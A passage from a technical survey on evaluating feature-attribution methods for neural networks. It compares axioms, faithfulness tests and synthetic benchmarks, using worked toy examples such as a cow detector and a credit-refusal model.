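Only the larger of the first two terms affects the output along the straight path, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the entire attribution. When the two terms are equal, the integral is undefined, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this same maximum as their example.

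Lerma and Lucas traced the problem to the original proof of completeness, which assumed it was enough for a model to be differentiable almost everywhere. The cow detector meets that condition, but the whole route lies in the small region where the detector isn't differentiable. Their corrected proof requires that the model be differentiable at almost every point of the route and that its output never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in input.

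### Which methods satisfy which axioms

Sarpong and Commey compare 27 methods on nine axioms. The table gives their entries for the six axioms above and some of the methods. "Depends" means the answer varies with the network, the settings or the version of the method.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Null feature | Symmetry | Linearity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
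| Exact Shapley | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | depends |
| DeepSHAP | depends | depends | yes | yes | yes | depends |
| Relevance propagation | yes | depends | depends | no | yes | depends |
| Gradient | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Grad-CAM | no | depends | depends | no | yes | depends |
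| Guided Backpropagation | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Occlusion | no | yes | depends | yes | yes | yes |
| RISE | no | yes | depends | yes | yes | yes |

Some of these entries look wrong. If swapping two features never changes the output, the output has the same slope in both when their values are equal, so the gradient does satisfy symmetry wherever it exists. Grad-CAM violates linearity because it discards negative values, so its attribution for −f is not minus its attribution for f. Sarpong and Commey also list Integrated Gradients as continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the input can't make the attribution jump. In the cow detector, however, the attribution jumps as the pasture value passes 1.

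RISE does worse on the null-feature axiom than "Depends" suggests. Its score for a feature is the average output over random masks that keep the feature. If each feature of the cow detector has a 50% chance of being kept, RISE returns (1, 1, 0.75), so the sky gets three quarters as much as the cow. A deletion test would not detect this, because the sky still ranks last.

Counting the entries in a row is also a poor way to choose a method. The gradient fails completeness because it measures slopes, which need not add up to the change in output.

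### From the formula to the software

The proofs apply to exact formulas, which software often only approximates. Computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every set of features, which means 8 sets for the cow detector, about a million for 20 features, and far too many to compute for a photograph. Programs therefore sample some of the sets or take shortcuts. DeepSHAP, for example, estimates Shapley values by passing contributions back through the network with rules based on DeepLIFT, so Shapley's theorem doesn't guarantee that its estimates satisfy the axioms.

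Integrated Gradients needs an integral, which programs approximate with a sum over a limited number of steps. The function 1 − e^(−5x), which Sarpong and Commey use to show why the gradient at the input can be misleading, also shows the effect of the number of steps. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993. If a program uses the slope at the end of each of 20 equal steps, the attribution is 0.874, which is 12% too low. With 300 steps it is 0.985. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest between 20 and 300 steps. Users can check for this error by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output.

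When inputs tie, Integrated Gradients can also give results that depend on how the function is coded. A programmer can write max(x₁, x₂) as max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂ or as max(0, x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Most software sets the slope of max(0, z) to 0 at z = 0, so for the cow detector Integrated Gradients returns (0, 1, 0) with the first version and (1, 0, 0) with the second. Both versions compute the same function, so the program violates implementation invariance as well as symmetry. The published proofs cover neither case because the exact method is undefined there.

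Many people average Integrated Gradients over several baselines, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) proves that the average keeps completeness and symmetry. Completeness here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baselines.

### Building a null feature to test the software

Khakzar and colleagues argue that methods should also have to satisfy axioms in experiments, since proofs can omit conditions and implementations can violate the axioms. Their main experiment tests the null-feature axiom on a network trained on ImageNet. They generate an image that contains a known null feature, because ordinary photographs have no known null features.

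They start with an image of random noise, X, and add two patches. Patch A should raise the network's score for class a. Patch N should raise the score for another class, b, but leave the score for a unchanged. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the pixels of the two patches at the same time. For patch A they minimize a loss that is low when the score for a is high, or when it reaches a chosen value. For patch N they minimize

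loss for b + [s(X with A and N) − s(X with A)]² + [s(X with N) − s(X)]²,

where s is the score for class a. The squared terms penalize any change in that score when patch N is removed, first with patch A present and then without it. These are the only two combinations of the other features, so if both terms reach zero, patch N is a null feature for class a.

The pixels come from a second, untrained network, which helps the optimization avoid poor solutions and gives the patches more natural textures. Khakzar and colleagues also move the patches during optimization so that the result doesn't depend on their position. They generated 1,000 images, each for a randomly chosen class, and compared the attribution for class a on patch N with the total.

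They used the same approach for two more tests. The class test uses one patch for each of two classes and measures how much the attributions for the classes overlap. The saturation test recreates the cow and pasture example with two patches that are each enough for the full score, and measures the correlation between the credit each patch receives.

| Method | Null patch (lower is better) | Class overlap (lower is better) | Saturation (higher is better) |
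|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.243 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | 0.469 | −0.571 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.212 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.703 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.310 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.221 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the model's score. It avoids the null patch almost completely, but when two patches are each sufficient it needs only one of them, so it ranks last on the saturation test. Guided Backpropagation ranks first on that test, but Khakzar and colleagues warn against reading this as fairness, because the method also credits patches that contribute nothing. Layer depth also matters. When they moved Grad-CAM++ from the last block of layers to the first, its null-patch score rose from 0.45 to 0.83.

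The patches are only approximately null. Khakzar and colleagues stopped the optimization at a threshold, and removing a supposedly null patch still changed the output by about 7% on average. A perfect method might therefore give the patch a little credit, so Extremal Perturbation's 0.047 may be as good as zero. The leftover effect is much too small to explain 0.534 or 1.03. Because an ordinary share can't exceed 1, as the last of these scores does, the scores are safer to use for comparing methods than to read as percentages.

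The result for Integrated Gradients doesn't contradict its proof either. The proof concerns single pixels that never affect the output, but patch N is null only as a whole. Suppose a two-pixel patch adds x₄ − x₅ to the output. Switching both pixels from 0 to 1 changes nothing, so the patch is null. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give the pixels 1 and −1, which correctly add up to zero, but a heatmap of absolute values will mark both as important. Patch N is also null only relative to the noise image, and a method with a black baseline makes a different comparison. Most users want to know whether a bright patch matters, and the experiment does show that they can't assume it does from an Integrated Gradients heatmap.

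Khakzar and colleagues maintain that the unnatural look of their images is harmless, because an attribution method should work for any input.

### What completeness and linearity cannot guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that attributions that satisfy the completeness and linearity axioms may not help users answer questions about how a model's output behaves close to the input. For example, a loan applicant rejected by a bank's model may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, or a doctor may want to know whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

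The theorem has three conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness and a weak form of linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline, or at least some of the baselines, lies outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
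- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

The theorem applies to any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The rule has one worst-case success rate on models whose output rises and another on models whose output falls. These two rates sum to at most 1, which is what a coin toss achieves.

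For a model f with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). The attribution therefore depends on the model's output at only those two points.

| Behaviour near the input | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Falls | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A function made of a few straight segments can produce any of these rows. The first three rows have the same attribution but different behaviour. The last has a different attribution from the first, even though the two functions behave identically near the input. For models with more features, the proof adds such functions together, and by linearity each feature keeps the attribution it would have alone.

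The theorem concerns what users can infer from an attribution. Sarpong and Commey instead summarize it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But completeness and linearity are compatible, since Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value each satisfy both.

The result describes the worst case, and attributions might work better on the networks that people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction of the effect and whether it was large. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing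 on images. Completeness can't fully explain the failures on images, since the gradient doesn't satisfy it.

People draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival, a measure of how well the treatment worked. The null-feature axiom guarantees that a null feature gets zero, but a feature that isn't null can also get zero, as the last row of the table shows.

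There are still ways to find out how a model responds to changes in its input. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. For small enough changes, the gradient always shows whether the output responds. Anyone who can run the model can also try the changes directly. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a model whose output changes gradually, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this works only for narrow questions.

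### Axioms as definitions

A defender of axioms can accept all of this. In Sarpong and Commey's view, choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, and that choice determines what the numbers mean. A complete attribution divides the difference between two outputs among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data, where the size of the output matters and not just its rank. If a customer pays 300 dollars more than a reference customer, a complete attribution divides that 300 dollars among the features. It isn't meant to predict what the premium would be if the customer paid off a credit card.

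This reply leaves the mathematics intact, but it weakens the original case for replacing experiments with axioms. A proof can show that an attribution divides the 300 dollars consistently, but not that a customer, a doctor or an engineer needs that division. Depending on how they plan to use the attribution, they may instead need to know what would happen after a particular change.

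## What each test assumes importance to be

Dividing the credit for an output among features and predicting the effect of a change are different tasks, and their correct answers can differ for the same model. The four families of test assume different tasks, so they favour different attributions. The difference is clearest when features are redundant.

### Redundant features

In the cow detector, where either the cow or the pasture is enough, occlusion gives the cow 0 and the Shapley value gives it one half. Neither number is a measurement error. We can replace the maximum with a minimum, so that the detector needs both the cow and the pasture, to help show what each number measures.

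| Calculation | Either is enough (maximum) | Both are needed (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Add one feature to the empty baseline | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Remove one feature from the full input | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Average over all orders (Shapley) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

Adding a feature to the baseline tests whether it is sufficient to produce the output, and removing it from the full input tests whether it is necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats these as two separate notions of importance. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes the Shapley value as the average amount by which a feature increases the sufficiency of a random set of other features. That average is the same for both detectors, although removing the pasture reduces one detector's output to 0 and has no effect on the other's.

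Whether the zeros are a fault depends on what the numbers are for. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an example in which leaving out each feature in turn assigns zero to both, and describes this as allocating too little of the performance. That is a fair complaint if the numbers are supposed to add up to the total. *MinShap* (2026) aims instead to find features that add nothing once the others are known. It replaces the Shapley average with the smallest contribution a feature makes to any set, which is 0 for both the cow and the pasture. Someone who wants to simplify the detector can drop either one, but not both.

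Features can also be redundant in the data but not in the model. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the example of two columns that always hold the same value and a model that averages them. If both columns contain 2, setting the first to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 1, so the model depends on the first column. But that column adds no information to the second, so a new model trained without it could predict just as well. Raskutti and colleagues regard these two findings as answers to different questions rather than competing estimates of one quantity, and they advise against benchmarking methods against each other unless the methods target the same notion of irrelevance.

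By that standard, the families of test are hard to combine because each defines the best attribution for the original cow detector differently.

| Test | What makes a feature important | Best attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | its removal from the full input changes the output | (0, 0, 0) |
| Deletion | removing it early helps to lower the output | any that ranks the sky last |
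| Localization, with a box around the cow | it lies in the marked region | (1, 0, 0) |
| Randomization | its attribution depends on the learned weights | none in particular |
| Completeness, symmetry and null feature | it earns a share of the change in output | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

### Removal tests as attribution methods

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that a removal test is itself an attribution method. For example, if AOPC deletes only one word, it gives the same number as leave-one-out, as occlusion is called in work on text. They conclude that the test measures how similar two attribution methods are rather than how faithful either one is.

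They tested this by comparing leave-one-out with two other methods, Marg and HEDGE, on a version of the language model BERT that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Marg averages over the words that could plausibly replace the one in question, and HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding. Each method ranked first when the test altered the text in the way most similar to the method's own procedure.

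| How the test alters the text (higher scores are better) | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the highest-ranked words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces the highest-ranked words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pads out the lowest-ranked words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Some of the margins are small, and the last row differs from the others in more than the removal rule. It keeps the important words and hides the rest, so it tests whether those words are sufficient, while the other rows test whether they are necessary. HEDGE won partly because of this difference.

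The argument is strongest for tests that remove one feature at a time. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) proves that occlusion gets the best possible score on two such tests. One checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class, and the other computes the rank correlation between the attributions and the effects of removing single words.

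It is weaker for curves that remove many features. Zhou and Shah scored methods on film reviews by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each averaged over the whole curve. Occlusion, which leaves out one feature at a time, scored 0.469, compared with 0.578 for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and 0.649 for LIME. A curve test therefore does not simply measure the effect of leaving out one feature.

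A program can search directly for the best ranking of the words. These curves depend only on the order of the words, and the total score is a sum over the steps, so the program can build a ranking one word at a time while keeping the 100 best partial rankings. This search scored 0.720 and took slightly less time than LIME. The hidden pseudo-ground truth of a curve test is therefore a ranking, not a set of values, and there may be more than one such ranking. In the cow detector, two of the six possible rankings tie for best on deletion, and four tie for best on insertion.

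Infidelity can determine the values themselves. Yeh and colleagues derive the best attribution for any sufficiently varied set of perturbations I, and their result simplifies to

a* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I · (f(x) − f(x − I))].

These are the coefficients of a linear regression that predicts the fall in output from the amounts removed. In the cow detector, this formula produced the odd attribution with a negative value for the sky. If the test uses only one perturbation, such as removing everything, the matrix has no inverse and every attribution with the right total is equally good.

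Perturbation tests therefore contain a pseudo-ground truth, which can be anything from a full attribution to a single sum. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use these tests to compare methods, because nobody can show that one way of altering the input is the faithful one. Zhou and Shah argue instead that every test defines an attribution method, the one that maximizes its score, and that every method defines a test, such as the distance from that method's output. On this view, a test's equivalence to a method is not a flaw, and the test should be judged by whether its definition of importance suits the purpose. For example, an editor who wants to know which words can be removed without changing a text's classification has a good reason to choose deletion.

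The definitions also overlap in practice. The rankings that Zhou and Shah found by search did best on a test that the search had not optimized for. Removing words in the ranked order changed the predicted class after an average of 25.2% of the words, compared with 28.1% for LIME and 40.6% for occlusion.

### The faithfulness functional

Covert (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that many attribution methods differ in just three respects: how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarize each feature's influence. Shanklin and colleagues describe tests in a similar way. Their faithfulness functional expresses the score of an explanation e for an input x as

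Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], with each comparison ω drawn from ν.

- The distribution ν determines which altered inputs x′ the test compares with x.
- The assessment rule ℓ determines how much each comparison counts for or against the explanation.
- The aggregation rule A combines the assessments into one number, usually by taking their mean.

Several familiar tests take the following form, where s is the model's score for the output, a is an attribution and R is a set of selected features. Each is written so that a higher value is better.

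| Test | Altered input x′ | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x − I, for random I | −(s(x) − s(x′) − a · (x − x′))² | mean |
| Comprehensiveness | x without R | s(x) − s(x′) | mean |
| Sufficiency | only R | s(x′) − s(x) | mean |
| AOPC | x with the top k regions replaced, for each k | s(x) − s(x′) | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | x with a random set of n features replaced | the fall in score, paired with the set's total attribution | correlation |

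For the Shapley attribution of the cow detector, infidelity with single removals involves three comparisons. The attribution predicts falls of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but the actual falls are all 0. The assessments are therefore −0.25, −0.25 and 0, with a mean of −0.17. Comprehensiveness for the cow alone involves one comparison, with the cow removed, so the mean is that comparison's assessment, 0.

Infidelity uses the same comparisons for every attribution and checks how well each attribution predicts the change in the model's output. Comprehensiveness uses the explanation earlier, to choose the one altered input on which that explanation is judged, and does not check any predictions the explanation makes. Comprehensiveness is more similar to AOPC, because the two share an assessment rule and differ only in their comparisons.

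Shanklin and colleagues impose conditions to keep the three parts separate. The test may not use the model again to select the altered inputs, and each assessment may use the model only through its scores for x and x′. Raising one assessment must never lower the total. A reconstruction must rank every pair of explanations as the original test does. They reconstruct eight tests under these conditions.

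The framework applies to one fixed model, so it leaves out tests that alter the model, such as randomization tests. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of ROAR, which removes features and retrains the model before measuring the effect. The framework also leaves out localization, which doesn't use the model's score. Completeness fits if one treats it as a measurement rather than an axiom, as Sarpong and Commey note some evaluations do. It then requires a single comparison, between the input and the baseline.

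### How accepted tests reverse a ranking

Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model, input and pair of explanations, the tests rank the two explanations in opposite orders. The definition doesn't require such reversals to be common.

Their counterexample has four features. With all of them present the score is 20, and removing features lowers it as follows.

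| Removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 15 | 19 |

Features 3 and 4 are partly redundant. Removing either one lowers the score only a little, but removing both eliminates almost all of it. Removing a feature never raises the score, and dividing the score by 20 gives a probability, so the example doesn't rely on an unusual model.

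The next table compares three attributions. Infidelity removes one feature at a time, and the other two tests use the two features with the highest attributions.

| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

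A different attribution scores best on each test. The first attribution matches the single removals exactly, so it gets a perfect infidelity score, but keeping only its top two features retains a score of just 1. Keeping features 2 and 3 retains the highest score, and removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score the most. The table contains exact results for a fully known function, so measurement error can't explain the disagreement.

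### Reasons for refusing credit

If tests can disagree without any of them being wrong, users need a reason to choose one over another. Shanklin and colleagues look for one in US credit law. A lender who refuses an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and official guidance requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The guidance doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons.

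Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for lenders that use machine learning. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the difference between their predicted log-odds of default among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a test of faithfulness. The test replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, giving each group a weight derived from the Shapley formula. It then computes the correlation between the fall in score and the fraction of the notice's factors in the group. For notices of equal length, this produces the same ranking as the average Shapley value. Writing the procedure this way makes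 it clear that the choice of reference profile and the treatment of interacting factors both need justification.

The reference profile is a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects the result. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) gives an example from simulated data, in which a variable averages 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. Its average contribution is 2 when the baseline is zero and 0 when the baseline is the variable's mean.

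For credit notices, Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons to use a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. One of the two example methods in the official guidance also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score, but this is weaker support because the other example uses the average of all applicants. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but the researchers' illustration used a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every variable.

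The setting doesn't determine how to treat interactions. Suppose missed payments add 3 to the log-odds, recent credit inquiries add 2.5, and a short credit history and heavy use of available credit share an effect of 4. In one version, the 4 applies only if both of those last two factors are bad, and in the other it applies if either one is. The table gives each factor's Shapley value and the improvement from correcting that factor alone.

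| Factor | Shapley, both versions | Corrected alone, if both are needed | Corrected alone, if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries in both versions. In the first version, if the record of credit use contained a mistake, correcting it would help the applicant more than fixing either listed factor, but the notice would give them no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve that problem, but in the second version it would give no importance to two factors that together account for the largest part of the refusal, just as occlusion gives none to the cow and the pasture.

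Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave this choice open. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, but the law requires principal reasons, not shares. A lender who uses the Shapley ranking still has to explain why the features with the largest shares are the reasons an applicant most needs to know.

### One property or an incomplete requirement

Researchers who find that tests disagree often conclude that faithfulness is one property and that the tests measure it badly. Ju and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately an attribution reflects the model's actual reasoning, and they doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly accurate test. Their circularity argument depends on this definition, because agreement with the effects of removing features is a poor substitute for faithfulness only if the two are different.

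In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) express ten tests in a common form and prove that, under certain conditions, one attribution is the best on all ten. They propose using it as the missing ground truth. But their common form replaces infidelity's squared error with a correlation, which changes what that test rewards.

The proof also assumes that there is an attribution for which removing a set of features with a higher total never has a smaller effect than removing a set with a lower total. No such attribution exists in the four-feature example. Feature 1 must have a higher value than feature 3, because removing feature 1 has an effect of 12 and removing feature 3 has an effect of 2. Feature 2 must also have a higher value than feature 4. Features 1 and 2 must then have a higher total than features 3 and 4, but removing features 1 and 2 together has an effect of only 14, compared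 with 19 for features 3 and 4.

Guo and colleagues also trained a network to approximate the ideal attribution, using the ten tests to select its training examples. It had the best overall results on the same ten tests across 12 tasks. This is evidence that one method can do well on many tests at once, but not that the tests share a single correct answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called faithfulness a "vague and incomplete" requirement for explanations. They studied models that first select some words from a text and then classify it using only those words. By the usual standard, the selected words are a faithful explanation because the classifier sees nothing else. Yet for one such model, the positions of the selected words were enough to predict its decision on 69% of film reviews, compared with 50% by guessing. The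 selection may therefore have encoded a decision already made, which would mislead anyone who took the words themselves to be the evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg propose that an explanation should also be accurate as people will understand it, whether they want to dispute a decision, debug a model or take its advice.

Shanklin and colleagues point out that an attribution is just a list of numbers, which can be read as a prediction of what removing each feature would do, as a ranking, or as a way to select a few features. Its accuracy is defined only once someone has chosen one of these readings, and the intended use can be the reason for the choice. They argue that the eight tests measure different quantities rather than one quantity imperfectly, because each reconstruction reproduces its test exactly and the quantities still differ.

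Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the tests do not reflect rival concepts of faithfulness, since all eight evaluate an explanation by the model's scores. This argument is less convincing, because their conditions exclude any test that works differently. Someone who thinks a faithful attribution must follow the model's internal computation, or depend on what the model learned, has a rival concept. The paper limits its conclusion to the kinds of explanation and test it covers.

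Within those limits, the exact examples favour the second view. If faithfulness were one property and the tests were just noisy measures of it, they should disagree less as we learn more about the model. We know everything about the cow detector and the four-feature function, and the tests still disagree. The first view is still right about some failures. Zhou and Shah found that random attributions scored 0.599 on one published test, higher than every real method they tried, and they traced this to a flaw in the test. A choice of purpose can't justify a result like that, or an estimate that changes with every random sample. Even a specific purpose with detailed rules may settle only some of the choices a test requires, as the credit notices show.

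## What can stand in for the correct answer

A researcher who has chosen a definition of importance still can't apply it to a trained network without knowing which features the network uses. Boxes that people draw around objects don't show this, because a classifier may rely on the background. Some researchers therefore design the training data so that they can infer what a network must have learned. Others also set the network's weights by hand, so they don't have to infer what it uses. A more recent approach checks how well the highest-ranked features predict the model's output on real data, without comparing them to an ideal answer.

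### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang built the BAM dataset ("Benchmarking Attribution Methods") by pasting cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. It has 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. Every image has two labels, so one network could learn to classify the object and another the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy to chance but did not lower the scene network's accuracy. Graying out the scenes had the opposite effect.

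These checks show that the pasted object matters more to the object network than to the scene network, but not how important any particular pixel is. A good attribution method should therefore give the object more credit in the object network. The model contrast score is the difference in credit between the two networks. We can imitate this comparison by giving the cow detector the weights (1, 0, 0) when it classifies the animal and (0, 1, 0) when it classifies the scene.

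| Attribution | Cow's credit, animal network | Cow's credit, scene network | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed mask | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mask gets no credit on this test, although it gets a perfect score when a box around the cow is used as the correct answer. Of the heatmap methods Yang tested on the real networks, Grad-CAM had the highest contrast, while Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps barely changed from one network to another.

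Two further measures need only one network. One counts how often a pasted object gets less credit for the scene network's output than the scenery it covers, and the gradient and Grad-CAM did best on it. The other adds a dog-shaped patch optimized to hardly change the network's outputs, much like the generated null features used to test axioms. In over 80% of images, most methods other than the gradient and Grad-CAM gave that area much more credit once the patch was added. The gradient did well on both measures but had low contrast, so the ranking of methods depends on the measure even within one constructed dataset.

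Yang also varied the importance of one object across ten networks by adding dogs to all the images of between one and ten scene classes. A dog helps to identify bamboo forests if it appears only there, but not if it appears in every class. Removing the dogs lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when only that class had them, and from 95% to 93% when all ten did. The drop was between 14 and 21 points for up to six classes and at most 2 points for seven or more, so the ten networks offer only two levels of importance to compare.

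### Labels that only an artifact can explain

Zhou and colleagues object that a network can ignore a pasted object even if the object always appears with the right label, because the background is an equally good clue. They found a similar problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. As with the cow and the pasture, a network trained on the dataset was accurate when it was given the animal alone, the background alone, or both, although the dataset's creators had concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background.

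One way to know which features a network uses is to make the original features uninformative. Researchers replace the labels with random ones and then add an artifact that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every positive image. A network that doesn't use the artifact can't do better than chance, so a network with high accuracy must be using it.

In one study, researchers trained 100 networks, each of which had to separate two similar bird species with the help of one of five artifacts: blurring, noise, a watermark, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all their attribution should fall in the altered region. None of the five attribution methods tested achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of its attribution there on average, compared with 40% for a random map.

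The correct region must include places where an artifact could have appeared but didn't. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network can recognize a negative image by its empty top edge, so attribution there may be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution in any area that one of the artifacts could occupy. This avoids penalizing correct attributions, but it doesn't specify how a method should divide attribution between the two edges.

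The same approach works for text. Researchers randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so that only the articles could predict the label. A network learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy. The articles received only 8.6% of its attention weight, which people sometimes read as attribution, close to their 7.9% share of the words. Models that select a set share of the words and classify from those alone did much better. All but one picked out nearly as many articles as that share allowed. However, when only half of each review had informative articles, these models also selected some of the uninformative ones.

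The coin toss can also be biased, so that each label survives with probability r, where r is at least one half. The original features then allow an accuracy a of at most r. For a network with perfect accuracy, Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide its gain over guessing between the artifact and the original features. The artifact's share is

½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − a)] / (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 − a ≥ 1.5 − r.

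The artifact should receive all the attribution when r = 0.5, at least 80% when r = 0.7, and at least half when r = 1, which is the same minimum as for the cow when the pasture is also sufficient. SHAP's attributions declined in this way as r increased for watermarks, but not for the other artifacts.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that all the credit belongs to the artifact. Zhou and colleagues argue that other features can only slightly distract a network with 95% accuracy, but accuracy depends on the predicted class, not on the score behind it. Suppose the score is 10w + x, where w is 1 if the image has a watermark, x is an irrelevant feature between 0 and 1, and any score above 5 counts as positive. The network is never wrong, but when w and x are both 1, a faithful attribution gives 9% of the credit to x. This effect is too small to explain SHAP's 69%, but a method that scored 91% might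 have made no error.

### Scenes that follow a known rule

Computer-generated images give researchers more control. In CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, a network answers questions about simple objects in artificial scenes, so each question determines which objects should matter for the answer.

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) used even simpler scenes and checked which rule the network had learned. The images are 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Any of the objects can be missing, so there are twelve combinations. A rule assigns a label to each combination, for example "positive if both boxes are present". The networks labeled new images of every combination almost perfectly. Because some combinations differ in just one object, these results show which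 objects change the prediction.

They tested ten leading methods on seven rules and counted an attribution as successful if more than half of it fell on the relevant objects. For the two rules that depend on a single object, most methods succeeded on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination with irrelevant objects for both rules. The other five rules involve several objects, and the only method to succeed on every combination for any of them was a version of relevance propagation, on the rule about both boxes. Scores fell when an image contained more objects, even if the rule was the same, and the worst scores fell further when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background.

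For some of the complex rules, the expected answer is open to dispute. Under one of them, if the large box is present, the label is 1 with the small box and 0 without it. If the large box is absent, the label is 0 for the letter A and 1 for B. An image with the large box, no small box and the letter B therefore has the label 0. Kim and colleagues expect the attribution for this image to highlight the large box and avoid the letter. Removing the large box would change the label to 1, while removing the letter would leave it at 0.

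The Shapley value gives a different answer. The rule doesn't cover an empty image, so we assume the network outputs 0 for it. If the letter is added first, it raises the output to 1, and the box then lowers it to 0. If the box is added first, neither object changes the output. Averaged over both orders, the letter gets 0.5 and the box gets −0.5. Exactly half of the absolute attribution falls on the letter, so the exact Shapley value fails the test. Some of the low scores on complex rules may therefore reflect this choice of definition rather than errors by the methods.

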